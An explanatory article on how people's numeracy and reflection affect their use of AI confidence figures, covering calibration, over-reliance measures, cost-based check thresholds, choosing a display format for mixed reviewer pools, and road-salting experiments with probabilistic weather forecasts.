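# How Reviewers' Numeracy Affects Their Use of AI-Stated Uncertainty

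## What AI-stated uncertainty is, and how numeracy, reflection and reliance are measured

An AI system labels a photograph of a mole "benign, confidence 72%". Someone then has to accept the answer or check it, perhaps by studying the picture again or sending the patient to a specialist. The 72% figure comes from a skin-cancer display that Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested on laypeople in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*.

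AI-stated uncertainty is any statement by an AI system about how likely its output is to be right or how far off it may be. The uncertainty format can be a percentage, a frequency ("72 out of 100"), a range, a word such as "probably", a picture, or an abstention, where the system declines to answer. A reviewer is the person who checks the output, and the reviewer pool is everyone who might be given that job. A hospital's pool could range from a professor of dermatology to a newly hired nurse.

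People in such a pool differ in numeracy, which Reyna and Brainerd define as the ability to understand and use numbers (*Numeracy, gist, literal thinking and the value of nothing in decision making*). They also differ in how readily they question a first answer. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether these differences affect how people use an AI's stated uncertainty, and whether some formats for stating it work better than others across a mixed pool. Their results depend heavily on what they showed people and how they measured the response.

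### Four statements that look alike

A percentage on a screen can mean quite different things, and displays often leave the reader to guess which.

**Confidence in one answer.** When an AI system reports "Confidence 72%" for a mole, the figure applies to its answer about that mole, and the next mole may get 95%. Of all the moles given 72%, the system's answer should be correct for about 72 in 100.

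**Overall accuracy**, such as "right in 80% of cases", describes the whole system and stays the same for every mole, easy or hard. The system behind the 72 got 12 of its 15 test moles (80%) right. But only 3 of the 15 were cancers, so a program that always answered "benign" would also have scored 80% while missing every cancer.

An AI can state **the probability of an event**, such as "28% chance of cancer" or "30% chance of rain tomorrow." These statements describe the world and don't commit the system to an answer. When only two answers are possible, subtracting the AI's confidence in one from 100% gives the probability of the other, so 72% confidence in "benign" means a 28% chance of cancer. With five possible diagnoses, the remaining 28% is spread over the other four, and the reader can't tell how much of it falls on the dangerous one. Wording matters even with two answers, because "benign,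 72%" can sound reassuring in a way that "28% chance of cancer" probably cannot.

An AI can state uncertainty as **a range around an estimate**, such as "6 mm across, 90% range 5 to 7 mm" for a mole. The range shows how far off the measurement may be. The 90% is the share of such ranges that should contain the true value, not the chance that the mole measures exactly 6 mm. If the system becomes less certain, the range widens but the 90% stays the same, so a reader who looks only at the percentage misses the change.

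### Calibration

All of these numbers are useful only to the extent that they match how often the system is right. This match is called calibration. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Nobody can check calibration on a single mole, because one answer is either right or wrong. Checking it takes many cases, grouped by the confidence the system gave them. Here are two invented systems with 300 answers each.

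| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, calibrated system | Right, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| 72% | 100 | 72 | 61 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 74 |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers in each row, weighted by the row's number of answers. It is zero for the calibrated system and (5 + 11 + 16) / 3, or about 11 percentage points, for the overconfident one. A reviewer who understands "72%" perfectly will still be misled by the overconfident system, arguably more so than a colleague who ignores the number.

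Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. The skin-cancer system's raw confidence averaged 88% on the 15 test moles, but it was right on only 80% of them. Cao and colleagues applied a statistical correction that lowered the average confidence to 80% and the example mole's figure from 82% to 72%. In a separate check of 50 moles, the correction cut the calibration error from 11 points to 6. These samples are small, but they show that the figure a reviewer sees may depend on a processing step the reviewer never hears about.

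Calibrated numbers are not always useful. The calibrated system in the table is right on 222 of 300 answers, or 74%. If it had printed "74%" beside every answer, it would still have been calibrated, but the percentages would not have helped the reviewer decide which answers to check.

### Testing numeracy

Psychologists measure numeracy with short math problems. One widely used set, which Lisa Schwartz and colleagues published in 1997, has three. In the easiest, people say how many heads to expect from 1,000 tosses of a fair coin (500). In the other two, they convert a 1% chance of winning into a number of winners among 1,000 ticket buyers (10) and 1 in 1,000 into a percentage (0.1%).

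Educated people find these questions too easy. Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring Risk Literacy*, gave them to 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former students, who averaged 2.4 out of 3. The same people averaged 9.7 on an eleven-question extension. In an earlier British study, trainee doctors averaged 95% on the eleven questions, and 64% got them all right. This is a problem for research on professional reviewers, because if nearly everyone scores at the top, a study can miss a link between numeracy and the use of AI.

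Cokely and colleagues built the Berlin Numeracy Test to distinguish levels of numeracy among such people. Its first item, the choir problem, describes a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom sing in a choir. Of the 500 singers, 100 are men, and of the 500 people who do not sing, 300 are men. The item asks for the probability that a man picked at random sings in the choir.

1. Count all the men: 100 singers plus 300 non-singers makes 400.
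2. Count the men who sing: 100.
3. Divide: 100 / 400 = 25%.

About half of the Berlin sample (52%) got it right. The arithmetic is no harder than in the coin question, but the difficulty is in choosing what to divide by. Someone who divides 100 by the 500 singers gets 20%, the chance that a singer is a man, and someone who divides by the whole town gets 10%. Reviewers of AI output can make the same mistake, because "what share of the moles the AI calls benign are benign?" and "what share of benign moles does the AI call benign?" sound alike but usually have different answers.

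The computer version of the test picks a harder or easier question after each answer. It takes two or three questions and under three minutes to place a person in one of four quarters relative to other educated people. The placements vary a lot between groups. Among 1,612 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where many researchers recruit participants, 49% fell in the lowest quarter and 13% in the highest. Among 51 American physician assistants about to graduate, 16% fell in each. Experiments on online workers therefore cover a different part of the scale from experiments on clinicians, and their results may not carry over.

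People who score higher on the test also tend to understand everyday risks better. The Berlin participants also answered questions about toothpaste claims, cancer screening and weather forecasts. The most numerate quarter got 84% right and the least numerate 66% to 68%, depending on the version of the test. The correlation was about 0.3, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.2 for the older tests. Many people with low scores still read these statements correctly.

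### Self-ratings, reflection and how far they overlap

Asking people how good they are with numbers is quicker than testing them. On subjective numeracy scales, people rate their ability at tasks such as working with fractions from 1 ("not at all good") to 6 ("extremely good"). These ratings correlate moderately with test scores. But Reyna and Brainerd argue that subjective numeracy is a judgement about oneself rather than a form of numeracy, and that stereotypes and the tendency of less able people to overrate their ability can distort it. This tendency matters in AI review because a reviewer who wrongly believes they understand "72%" has no reason to ask what it means.

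Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check and override a tempting first answer. In the best-known test item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker must find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05. An AI's answer is also a tempting first answer, so researchers suspect that people who catch the ten-cent error might catch an AI's errors too.

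The bat-and-ball problem also requires some mathematics, so a person can fail it either by not stopping to check or by checking and getting the mathematics wrong. A later version of the test uses riddles with little arithmetic, such as what place you are in after passing the runner in second place (the answer is second).

Need for cognition is how much a person says they enjoy effortful thinking. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire that has no right answers. It differs from thinking ability in roughly the way subjective numeracy differs from tested numeracy, since people who enjoy effortful thinking may or may not be good at it.

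In the Berlin sample, the paper version of the Berlin Numeracy Test correlated at least as strongly with the Cognitive Reflection Test, the three-problem test that includes the bat and ball, as with other measures of numeracy. The correlation was 0.56 with the Cognitive Reflection Test and 0.50 with each of the two older numeracy tests. This is partly because many people score near the top of the older tests, which weakens any correlation with them. The Berlin test also correlated 0.53 with a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Its correlations with persistence and the drive to achieve were close to zero, so it does not seem to measure how hard people try in general.

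The two tests correlate at 0.56, so they share only about a third of their variation (0.56 squared is 0.31). The numeracy test still predicted people's understanding of risk after Cokely and colleagues controlled for reflection, though its weight in the prediction fell from 0.34 to 0.23. Numeracy and reflection are therefore separable, but a study has to measure both to tell their effects apart. If a study measures only numeracy and finds that numerate people make better use of an AI's confidence, the cause could instead be a habit of checking, or general intelligence.

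### Measuring reliance

Reliance is acting on AI output, while trust is an attitude toward the AI. A reviewer may distrust a system and still follow it because the queue is long. Most experiments measure reliance by having people answer, showing them the AI's answer, and then letting them answer again.

Suppose a reviewer goes through ten moles this way. The AI is right on seven of them.

| Moles | Reviewer's first answer | AI's answer | What the reviewer does | Final answer |
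|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | right | keeps it | right |
| 1 | wrong | wrong | keeps it | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | switches | right |
| 1 | wrong | right | keeps it | wrong |
| 1 | right | wrong | switches | wrong |
| 1 | right | wrong | keeps it | right |

The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the reviewer changes to the AI's answer. With five disagreements and three switches, the rate is 60%. Researchers leave out cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start because reviewers rarely change their answers in them. In the skin-cancer experiment, people who had already given the AI's answer changed it in only 6 of 375 cases.

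*Over-reliance* is following the AI when it is wrong. The AI was wrong on three moles, and the reviewer ended up with its answer on two of them, which gives a rate of two out of three. But the reviewer had made one of those two mistakes unaided. A stricter count includes only the moles where the reviewer started out right and the AI was wrong, which gives one out of two. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the AI when it is right. The reviewer did this once, which is one in seven of the AI's right answers, or one in three of the right answers the reviewer first disagreed with. Studies use both kinds of count, and percentages from one kind cannot be compared with percentages from the other.

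*Weight of advice* applies when people give numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose that, for one of the two moles on which the reviewer switched from wrong to right, the reviewer first put the chance that it was benign at 40%, saw the AI's 72%, and settled on 56%. The weight is 16 / 32, or 0.5, and the answer changes from cancer to benign. If the reviewer started at 20% on the mole where they wrongly kept the answer "cancer", saw the same 72% from the AI, and ended at 46%, the weight is 26 / 52, again 0.5, but the answer doesn't change. The AI influenced the reviewer equally in both cases, but the switch rate counts only the first.

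### Why agreement is a poor sign of oversight

The reviewer in the table ended up agreeing with the AI on eight moles out of ten and got seven right. Suppose a second reviewer gives the same first answers, then switches on all three moles where the AI disagreed and was right, and keeps the first answer on both where it disagreed and was wrong. This reviewer also agrees with the AI on eight out of ten and has a switch rate of 60%, but gets nine right. A third reviewer copies the AI every time, agrees on ten out of ten, and gets seven right. Neither the agreement rate nor the switch rate distinguishes the first reviewer from the second. Distinguishing them requires knowing which of the AI's answers were wrong, which people in ordinary work often learn late or never. Many workplaces cannot compute a switch rate either, because their reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own.

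Copying the AI raises a reviewer's score if the AI is right more often than the reviewer. But a reviewer who copies the AI catches none of its errors, so the organisation could get the same result without a reviewer.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants four hard two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023 that had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. They knew only that it was right most of the time. After the conversation, the average probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their accuracy rose from a little over half to 71%, still below the 75% that the AI scored alone.

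The participants had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong. Measured in log-odds, they moved about half as far towards its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. But they still did no better than if they had simply copied the AI's answers. A manager who looked only at the rise in agreement could have mistaken it for good teamwork.

The EU AI Act sets its standard for oversight in similar terms. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I.

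## Theory: how a misread probability becomes a bad decision

A reviewer who sees "benign, confidence 72%" can accept the answer or check it. Accepting it could mean missing a cancer, and checking it takes time. Whether 72% is high enough to accept depends on how bad a missed cancer would be compared with the time spent checking.

### When to check

Suppose a missed error costs L, a check costs c, and checking finds every error. If the AI is right with probability p, accepting its answer costs (1 − p)L on average. The reviewer should therefore check when

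(1 − p)L > c

Suppose a missed error is a loss of L = 50 and a check is a loss of c = 5, in any shared unit. If the AI's answer is right with probability p = 0.72, accepting it unchecked has an expected loss of 0.28 × 50 = 14. That is more than 5, so the reviewer should check even though the AI is probably right. The two options have equal expected loss at p = 1 − c/L = 0.90, and above that the reviewer should accept.

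The threshold also depends on the answer. If the screen shows "cancer, confidence 72%", the possible error is a false alarm. If a false alarm costs only 10, the threshold falls to 1 − 5/10 = 50%, and the reviewer should accept the answer, whereas a "no cancer" answer with the same 72% confidence calls for the opposite action.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) derives a rule that allows for reviewers' own mistakes. With the symbols above, the threshold is a − c/L, where a is the chance that the reviewer gets the case right working alone. When a is 1, this is the simple rule. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time has a threshold of 70% and should accept the 72% answer, because the expected loss is 14 for accepting and 15 (5 + 0.20 × 50) for working alone. Two reviewers who understand the 72% equally well can therefore be right to act differently,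 so an experimenter can't conclude that someone who accepts the answer misread the probability.

The formula assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on every case, takes the AI's confidence at face value, and always picks the option with the better expected result. These are strong assumptions, and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) partly relaxes them with a model in which workers choose how hard to check. More thorough checks take more effort, any check may miss an error, and a worker who finds one has to redo the task. In this model, only a worker's efficiency at the task matters before AI is introduced, but afterward their reliability at checking matters too. If numeracy makes people better checkers, it could therefore matter more in a job once that job involves reviewing AI output.

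Reviewers can sometimes also reject an answer without checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy then has two thresholds. If rejecting a right answer carries a loss of 25 and the other losses stay the same, the reviewer should reject an answer with less than a 20% chance of being right, check it between 20% and 90%, and accept it above 90%.

### What a misreading costs

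Now consider a reviewer who reads any confidence above 50% as "yes". Take the two invented systems again, the calibrated one and the overconfident one, with 100 answers at each level of confidence. With L = 50 and c = 5, the average costs per answer are:

| Stated confidence | Checking | Accepting, calibrated system | Accepting, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 72% | 5 | 14 | 19.5 |
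| 90% | 5 | 5 | 13 |

With the calibrated system, the "yes" reader accepts everything and loses 13 per answer, while a reviewer who accepts only at 90% loses 5. Both saw the same accurate numbers, so the difference of 8 comes entirely from the misreading.

The overconfident system increases both reviewers' losses. The reviewer who follows the rule accepts the 90% answers expecting to lose an average of 5 on each but loses 13, which raises their overall average loss from 5 to 7.7. The "yes" reader's average loss rises to 18.3. Neither can see on the screen that answers marked "90%" are right only 74% of the time. An organisation generally needs pilot cases with human-verified answers to discover this, according to *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

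A system can also be underconfident. If it is right on 95% of the answers it labels 85%, a reviewer who follows the rule pays 5 for each check to avoid an average loss of 2.5.

Reading everything above 50% as "yes" does no harm if a missed error costs 10 instead of 50, because the threshold is then 50% and the "yes" reader makes the right decision every time. Careful reading saves nothing over checking everything in the table's example. None of the answers there is above 90%, so a reviewer who ignored the numbers and checked them all would also pay 5. Using the stated confidence saves money when some answers are clearly above the threshold. At 98%, for example, accepting costs only 1.

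### Why numeracy might matter

Someone who treats 72% as "yes" may be able to calculate that 28% is left over. Psychologists have several explanations for why people who can do the arithmetic differ in how they use the number.

Reyna and Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store a number both *verbatim*, as the exact "72%", and as a *gist*, its bottom-line meaning, such as "probably harmless" or "could be cancer". People don't calculate the gist from the exact number, and they tend to base decisions on the simplest gist that separates their options, often just "some" versus "none". Reviewers will tend to accept the AI's answer if their gist is "probably harmless" and check it if their gist is "could be cancer", but neither gist distinguishes 72% from 95%.

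The best evidence for this comes from a puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. When the same options are worded in terms of deaths, most prefer the gamble. If experimenters delete the words about saving no one, while making sure participants still understand the gamble, the preference for certainty disappears. Fuzzy-trace theory explains this because the deletion removes the contrast between saving some people and saving none. A theory in which people weigh up the amounts can't easily explain it, since the deleted part adds zero to the expected number of lives saved.

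On this view, being good at calculation isn't enough to make good decisions and can even lead to worse ones. Reyna and Brainerd describe a study in which more numerate people compared charities by the ratio of lives saved and so chose programmes that saved thousands fewer people.

In *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024) tested the theory on 205 online workers. The workers used a tool that reports how a web link has spread on social media, and judged whether the link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. All of them read how the tool calculates its figures, and half also read a "bottom line" explaining what high figures suggest. On a seven-point scale, ratings of a clearly coordinated link and a clearly uncoordinated one differed by 2.0 points among workers who read the bottom line and 1.0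 point among those who didn't. The benefit remained when the researchers controlled for whether people had reported the exact figures correctly and, in a separate analysis, when they controlled for numeracy and reflection.

This is encouraging for the theory, but it isn't a clean test, because only the bottom-line group learned which figures point to a campaign. They had more information as well as a better gist. Participants also failed to distinguish a "possibly coordinated" link from a "definitely coordinated" one, with or without the bottom line. That fits the idea that people sort things into "some" and "none". Confusing the two links would do little harm if a reviewer should check both, but it would matter if the reviewer could reject the "definitely coordinated" one outright.

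The psychologist Ellen Peters and her colleagues give numeracy a larger role. They argue that numerate people draw more meaning from numbers, including clearer feelings about whether a number is good or bad. *Numeracy and decision making* (Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2006) reported four studies, and *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk* (Peters, 2008) describes several of the group's experiments. In one, people could win a prize by drawing a coloured jellybean from a bowl with 9 coloured beans out of 100 or from a bowl with 1 out of 10. The second bowl gives the better chance, but 33% of the less numerate chose the first, compared with 5% of the more numerate.

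In another experiment, closer to AI review, people rated a student's exam performance higher when they read "74% correct" than when they read "26% incorrect", and the difference was larger among the less numerate. Controlling for self-reported SAT scores, a rough proxy for intelligence, didn't change this result. Peters suggests that numerate people convert one figure into the other in their heads. If so, a numerate reviewer who sees "benign, 72%" would also think of a 28% chance of cancer, while a less numerate one would respond mainly to the reassuring word "benign".

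Drawing more meaning from numbers can also lead to worse judgments. In another experiment, people rated a bet with a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9 at 9.4 out of 20 on average. A second group rated the same bet with an added risk of losing five cents at 14.9, even though the added risk makes it worse. Peters and colleagues later found this mistake only among the highly numerate, who seem to have found the $9 more impressive when they compared it with the five-cent loss. A display that puts a small, irrelevant figure next to an AI's confidence might mislead numerate reviewers in the same way.

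In the remaining account, Ghazal, Cokely and Garcia-Retamero (2014) argue in *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples* that numerate people do better partly because they think for longer and judge their own answers more accurately. The researchers asked 3,990 Dutch newspaper readers about a fictional drug trial. Of 800 people who didn't take the drug, 80 died, and of 100 who took it, 16 died. The death rate was higher with the drug (16%) than without it (10%), but the drug looks helpful if one compares only the number of deaths. Participants rated how helpful the drug was and then how confident they were in that rating.

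Among the least numerate quarter on the Berlin test's scale, 27% were overconfident in their answers, compared with 8% among the most numerate. A second sample of 1,418 people showed a similar but smaller difference, 29% against 16%. The evidence that more numerate people think for longer is much weaker. The correlation between numeracy and time spent on a set of financial questions was only 0.07 in the first sample and was not statistically significant in the second.

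Many reviewers may wrongly believe they understand "72%". In an earlier study that Ghazal and colleagues cite, 70% of participants called themselves good with numbers, but only 2% of that group answered three numeracy questions correctly.

### What happens when the format changes

These accounts are largely compatible, and a reviewer could have all three problems, but the remedies differ. The table lists the predictions that seem to follow from each account when a new format replaces a plain percentage. The "gap" is the difference between high- and low-numeracy reviewers in how well they use the AI's confidence.

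| Account | Smaller gap | Larger gap | Same gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide on the gist | The format states a bottom line that numerate reviewers had already grasped | The format adds figures whose gist only some reviewers can see | The format gives everyone a bottom line they lacked |
| Numerate people draw more meaning | The format does the conversion, such as adding "28% chance of cancer" | The format adds useful figures that only numerate reviewers compare | The new wording leaves the same conversion to the reader |
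| Numerate people check themselves more | The format exposes a misreading, for example through feedback | The format rewards extra thought | The format looks clearer, but people who misread it still don't notice |

Researchers most often predict that labels and pictures will narrow the gap between more and less numerate readers. *"R" you getting this?* (2024), a study of how the public understands infection statistics, gives the usual reasoning that numerate readers can work out what a figure means without help, so these aids should mostly benefit everyone else. Less numerate readers may also need only a prompt. According to *Money matters (especially if you are good at math)*, they can compare numbers when something motivates them to, but may not be in the habit of doing so.

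But telling reviewers to think harder could widen the gap. Reyna and Brainerd describe an experiment in which instructions to reason analytically helped numerate people solve probability problems only if they also had high general ability. Such instructions are of little use to people who don't know what to do differently. Pictures may help more. In *Visual aids improve diagnostic inferences and metacognitive judgment calibration*, patients who were given them became more accurate and better at judging their own accuracy.

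Researchers haven't settled whether numeracy reduces or increases the effect of wording. In the exam experiment, numerate people were less affected by wording, but *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk* (2024) reports that numerate people were more affected when choosing between political deals.

It is also hard to detect whether a format's effect depends on numeracy. *Revisiting the Open Sampling format* compared a graphical display of gambles with a written description in two similar studies. The effect of the format varied with numeracy in the study with 272 people (p = 0.005) but not detectably in the one with 121 (p = 0.38). The smaller study's estimate was in the same direction and about half as large, so that study may have had too few people. In experiments on AI displays, "numeracy made no difference" could likewise mean that the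 gap between more and less numerate people stayed the same or that the sample was too small to tell.

### From reading the number to acting on it

Between seeing "72%" and deciding what to do, a reviewer has to get several things right:

1. **Read it.** The reviewer notices the figure and sees that it applies to this mole, not to the system's overall record.
2. **Understand it.** Of 100 answers like this one, about 28 will be wrong.
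3. **Compare it.** The reviewer weighs the figure against their own chance of being right, anything they know that the AI doesn't, and the costs of an error and a check.
4. **Act on it.** The reviewer accepts or checks, in a workplace with deadlines and managers.

Numeracy tests and comprehension questions mostly measure understanding. A new format can improve understanding and leave reliance exactly as it was.

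Correcting a misreading sometimes leaves the decision unchanged because the old decision was right. A reviewer who thought 72% meant "nearly certain" may learn what it means and still accept, because their own accuracy is only 80%. The decision can also stay the same because the reviewer spends their own time on a check, while the hospital and the patient bear most of the harm from a missed cancer. If the reviewer personally loses only 10 from a missed error, their own threshold is 50% even though the hospital's is 90%, and understanding the number better won't close that gap.

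People can also take in the uncertainty without changing their answer. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, cite experiments in which a less certain AI prediction lowered people's confidence but didn't change how often they followed it. They suggest that people replace the question "how likely is this outcome?" with "how good is this evidence?" Weak evidence then makes them less sure of the answer it points to, when it should make them consider a different one.

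Mikhaylova and colleagues see this as a form of *base-rate neglect*, which means ignoring how common something is. Suppose an AI flags 80% of cancers and 20% of harmless moles, and 5% of moles are cancers. Out of 1,000 moles, it flags 40 of the 50 cancers and 190 of the 950 harmless ones. (Medical researchers call counts like these natural frequencies.) Only 40 of the 230 flagged moles, or 17%, are cancers. A reviewer who knows that the system "catches 80% of cancers" and treats a flag as an 80% chance of cancer has understood the percentage but ignored how few moles are cancers. Calibrated confidence in a single answer already accounts for the base rate, but only if the clinic's patients resemble those on whom the developers checked the calibration.

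A reviewer can accept an AI's answers at the same rate that the AI is right and still make many bad decisions. If the AI is right on 80 answers out of 100 and the reviewer accepts 80 of the 100 at random, the reviewer will on average accept 16 of the 20 errors and reject 16 right answers.

Workplace pressures can change what people do with a number they understand. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator would use the results to decide who got more work. When the evaluator could see only accuracy, workers switched to the AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the rate fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

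The workers had the same AI either way. They seem to have feared that relying on it would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. The fear was reasonable, because when Almog later had some of them evaluate others, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer. Even if a format had persuaded such workers that the AI was right, they might well have remained unwilling to be seen agreeing with it.

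Finally, an average can stay the same even when individual decisions change. If a clearer format leads ten reviewers to stop accepting a doubtful answer and ten others to start accepting a good one, their decisions improve but the acceptance rate stays the same.

### Choosing one format for a mixed pool

Most organisations show every reviewer the same display, so they need to choose one format for the whole pool. As an invented example, suppose 95% of high-numeracy reviewers and 60% of low-numeracy reviewers use format A correctly, and the figures for format B are 85% and 80%. If w is the fraction of the pool with low numeracy, the percentage of all reviewers who use the format correctly is 95 − 35w for format A and 85 − 5w for format B.

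| Low-numeracy share of the pool | Average, format A | Average, format B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 85% |
| 10% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| One third | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Half | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| All | 60% | 80% |

A and B have the same average when one third of the pool has low numeracy. An organisation that chooses by the average should pick A below that share and B above it, so relying on results from a different group of people is risky. If "low numeracy" means the lowest quarter on the Berlin test, an experiment on the Mechanical Turk workers (49% in that quarter) would favour B, 83% to 78%. For the physician assistants (16% in that quarter), A would be better, 89% to 84%.

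The simple average also gives every mistake equal weight. Suppose low-numeracy reviewers mistakenly accept a 72% answer, which costs 9 more than checking it, and high-numeracy reviewers needlessly check a 98% answer, which costs 4 more than accepting it. If we weight the mistakes by these extra costs, the formats break even when only 18% of the pool has low numeracy.

An organisation could instead choose the format that is best for the worst-served group. That is B whatever the mix of reviewers, because its lower figure is 80% and A's is 60%. The argument for this criterion is that patients don't choose their reviewer, and under format A their protection from the AI's errors depends heavily on who is on duty. The argument against it is that it ignores the size of each group. If only 1% of reviewers have low numeracy, choosing B lowers the average from about 95% to 85%. B also narrows the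 gap between the groups from 35 points to 5 partly by making the high-numeracy reviewers worse, so a smaller gap isn't an improvement in itself.

An organisation that has never tested its reviewers' numeracy doesn't know which row of the table applies to it, so B is probably the safer choice. On average, B does at most 10 points worse than A, if all the reviewers are highly numerate, while A can do 20 points worse than B if none are.

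## Experiments in weather forecasting: who benefits from a stated probability

Formats A and B are hypothetical. An organisation faces a dilemma between them only if real formats also suit some people and fail others. Weather forecasting is a useful field for checking this, because researchers have often compared forecasts with and without a stated probability, and a few also tested people's numeracy.

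Grounds's dissertation, *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (2016), reports three of the most detailed experiments, in which 1,510 people decided night after night whether to salt icy roads. Grounds and the psychologist Susan Joslyn published a journal version in 2018. In the dissertation, Grounds concludes that more numerate people made better decisions when they saw probabilities, and that probabilities did not substantially harm any group. The data support both conclusions, but the more numerate people's advantage seems to have little to do with reading probabilities.

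### The road-salting task

Each participant managed a road maintenance company for two imaginary 30-night winter months, with a budget of $36,000 a month. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. If a participant didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $6,000 penalty. The accept-or-check rule applies here, with salting in place of checking, so the best policy is to salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 1,000 / 6,000, or 17%. Participants knew the costs, but nobody told them the threshold.

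Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, which was always between 32°F and 37°F (0°C to 3°C). Some people saw only that, while others also saw the probability of freezing, advice on whether to salt, or both. The advice came from a "decision support aid" that recommended salting whenever the probability of freezing reached 17%. After each decision, the screen showed the actual temperature and the new balance.

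The forecasts came from weather records for two cities in Washington State, and the probabilities were well calibrated. For example, it froze on 2 of the 18 nights with a stated 10% to 16% chance of freezing.

Grounds scored decisions by their expected cost, so luck did not affect the scores. Salting always counted as $1,000. Not salting counted as $6,000 times the probability of freezing, so not salting when that probability was 40% counted as $2,400, whether or not it froze. The numeracy test had seven questions, including the coin toss and the choir problem.

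The first study recruited 261 workers on Mechanical Turk and paid them a flat $1. The second recruited 421 students and the third recruited another 828 online workers, and both paid participants a bonus for money left in the budget. The table shows the average expected cost per night after Grounds dropped people who seemed not to be paying attention.

| Forecast shown | Online, no bonus (249 people) | Students, bonus (339) | Online, bonus (695) |
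|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $1,071 | $1,100 | $1,053 |
| Temperature and advice | $1,044 | $1,096 | $1,032 |
| Temperature and probability | $1,048 | $1,051 | $1,020 |
| Temperature, probability and advice | not tested | $1,021 | $1,012 |

In the two studies with a bonus, showing the probability along with the temperature saved $49 and $32 a night, which are medium-sized effects (0.62 and 0.53 standard deviations). People who saw probabilities also trusted the forecasts more in the first and third studies. Numeracy did not predict trust in any of the three studies.

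The saving in the first study was $23, which was not statistically significant. Grounds suggests that people need an incentive before they will make the effort to use a probability. But the margin of error on the $23 is about $31 either way, which easily includes the $32 from the third study, so the bonus may have made no difference.

Even the best group had a higher average cost than the $1,000 a night a manager would have paid by ignoring the forecasts and always salting. Given the mix of forecasts, the expected cost was about $930 a night for a manager who made the best decision for each forecast, and about $1,480 for one who never salted.

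The bonus may partly explain the gambling. It paid $1 for every $2,000 left above $12,000, the amount that remained after salting on all 60 nights. Participants who salted every night therefore earned no bonus, the same as those who took risks and finished below $12,000. Since gambling couldn't cost participants any real money, some of it may have been sensible.

### Did numerate people benefit more?

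In all three studies, people who scored higher on the numeracy test made better decisions with the probability forecast. If they did so because they understood the probability better, numeracy should have mattered less for people who saw only a temperature. This table shows how many more dollars people saved per night for each extra correct answer on the test.

| Forecast shown | Online, no bonus | Students, bonus | Online, bonus |
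|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $24 | $1 | $8 |
| Temperature and advice | $21 | $17 | $7 |
| Temperature and probability | $24 | $16 | $7 |
| Temperature, probability and advice | not tested | $10 | $14 |

In both online studies, numeracy made about as much difference to people who saw no probability as to people who saw one. Among the students, numeracy made almost no difference to those who saw only the temperature, but each correct answer on the numeracy test was worth $16 to those who also saw the probability.

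Grounds concluded that numeracy mattered to a similar extent across formats. That conclusion rests on the margins of error mostly overlapping, which is a weak test. For the students, comparing the figures directly using their standard errors gives a difference between the two formats of about $16, give or take $14. Pooling that comparison across the three studies, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a difference of $2, give or take $6. Stating the probability may have widened the gap between more and less numerate people a little, or not at all.

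When the forecast gives only "34°F", numerate people's advantage may come from being better at guessing the chance of frost from the temperature. Grounds also suggests that they may see more easily that a $6,000 penalty justifies salting on nights when frost is unlikely. If the second explanation is right, the advantage comes from weighing costs rather than reading the forecast, and a clearer uncertainty format wouldn't remove it.

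The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In the third study, seeing the probability helped about as much as getting four more answers right on a seven-question test, but in the first study it helped only about as much as getting one more right.

### Did probabilities harm less numerate people?

Grounds looked separately at people who got two or fewer of the seven numeracy questions right. Their decisions did not differ significantly between formats in any study.

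On its own, this is weak evidence that probabilities are harmless. Only 58 students scored that low, and they were split across four formats, so the study could easily have missed harm. The third study is more informative because it had 237 low scorers. Those who saw the probability had an expected cost of $1,035 a night, compared with $1,070 for those who saw only the temperature.

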